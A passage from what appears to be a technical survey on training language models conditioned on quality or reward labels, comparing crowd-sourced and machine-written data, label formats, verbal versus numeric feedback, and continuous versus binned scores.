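| Crowd-sourced data, labels | 7.44 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 1,001 |

On the machine-written data, labels and the second stage raised MT-Bench scores a little, but scores on the other two tests did not improve. The researchers also used MT-Bench to choose between versions of a model during training, so it is the least independent of the three tests.

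On the crowd-sourced data, labels improved results on every test by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues explain that the crowd-sourced replies varied widely in quality, while the machine-written ones were mostly good already. In theory, conditioning also has little effect when nearly all text carries the top label, because that label's share $q$ is then close to 1 and even a perfect model moves only $\log(1/q)$ nats, which is close to zero.

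Reply length allows a rough comparison of requested and achieved scores. In the human ratings, replies averaged 2.0 for verbosity and 1,493 characters in length. Models asked for verbosity 2 wrote between 1,444 and 1,523 characters on the machine-written data, but the model without labels wrote 1,514, so the similar lengths are weak evidence that the label had an effect. Requesting 2 for complexity and verbosity gave better replies than requesting 4, which is stronger evidence that the label had some effect.

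With several scores, the user also has to decide which combination to request, since no reply may be able to reach the highest value of every score at once. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put several reward values in the prompt and train by ordinary fine-tuning. At sampling time, a rule derived from a simplified optimisation problem converts the user's priorities into the values to request. The rule is meant to produce replies that can't improve on one reward without losing on another. They report good results with about a tenth of the computing time of a reinforcement-learning baseline.

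### Digits, special tokens and embeddings

A perfectly trained model would learn the same target distribution from the digit "4", a special token for the fourth bin or a learned vector for the number 4, as long as they mark the same texts. In a real network, the form of the label affects how much the model learns about one score from examples of another. Special tokens start out unrelated, so the network has to learn their order, whereas a linear embedding places nearby scores close together from the start.

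Zhou and Levine tested whether the plain policy would follow the label if the label were fed in differently. The standard version uses the advantage to rescale the network's internal values at every layer. The alternative used a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, with more than twice as many parameters, and fed in the advantage as a separate token. The label then changed the actions more, but the gradients still hardly depended on whether the label was correct, and success rates were slightly lower. Using a more expressive network did not make up for the lack of better training data and the separate correction.

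*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) tested whether a model learns degrees of helpfulness and harmlessness better from words than from numbers. Fixed rules converted scores from the same reward model into either words or numbers. The model trained on verbal labels stayed close to the fine-tuned model it started from, and its perplexity was similar to that of a model trained with DPO. The model trained on numeric labels, an adaptation of SteerLM, drifted away from its starting point and reached a very large perplexity.

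The ideal target probably doesn't explain that drift. Conditioning on a label $c$ moves a perfect model at most $\log(1/p(c))$ nats from the distribution of its training replies, where $p(c)$ is the fraction of those replies with that label. For a label on one reply in a hundred, the limit is 4.6 nats for the whole reply, or about 0.05 nats per token if the reply has 100 tokens. A very large perplexity suggests that the numeric model learned its labels badly, or that the requested label was so rare that the model had few training examples of it. The choice of words and the mapping from scores to labels were ad hoc, so the result isn't evidence that numbers are always worse than words.

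It remains unclear whether continuous scores work better than bins for text. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* suggests that continuous scores should make training more efficient because binning loses information, but describes this as "yet to be empirically shown". It also notes that good and bad tokens are easier to implement, since a score vector requires changes to the positions, attention masks and training labels of the tokens around it. Fan and colleagues trained one model with three quality levels and another with a finer score on the same web text, but they tested both with an empty label. A direct test would be to request several scores from each model, grade the replies with a scorer not used for labelling, and compare the full distribution of grades with the slice, truncation or tilt that the labels define.
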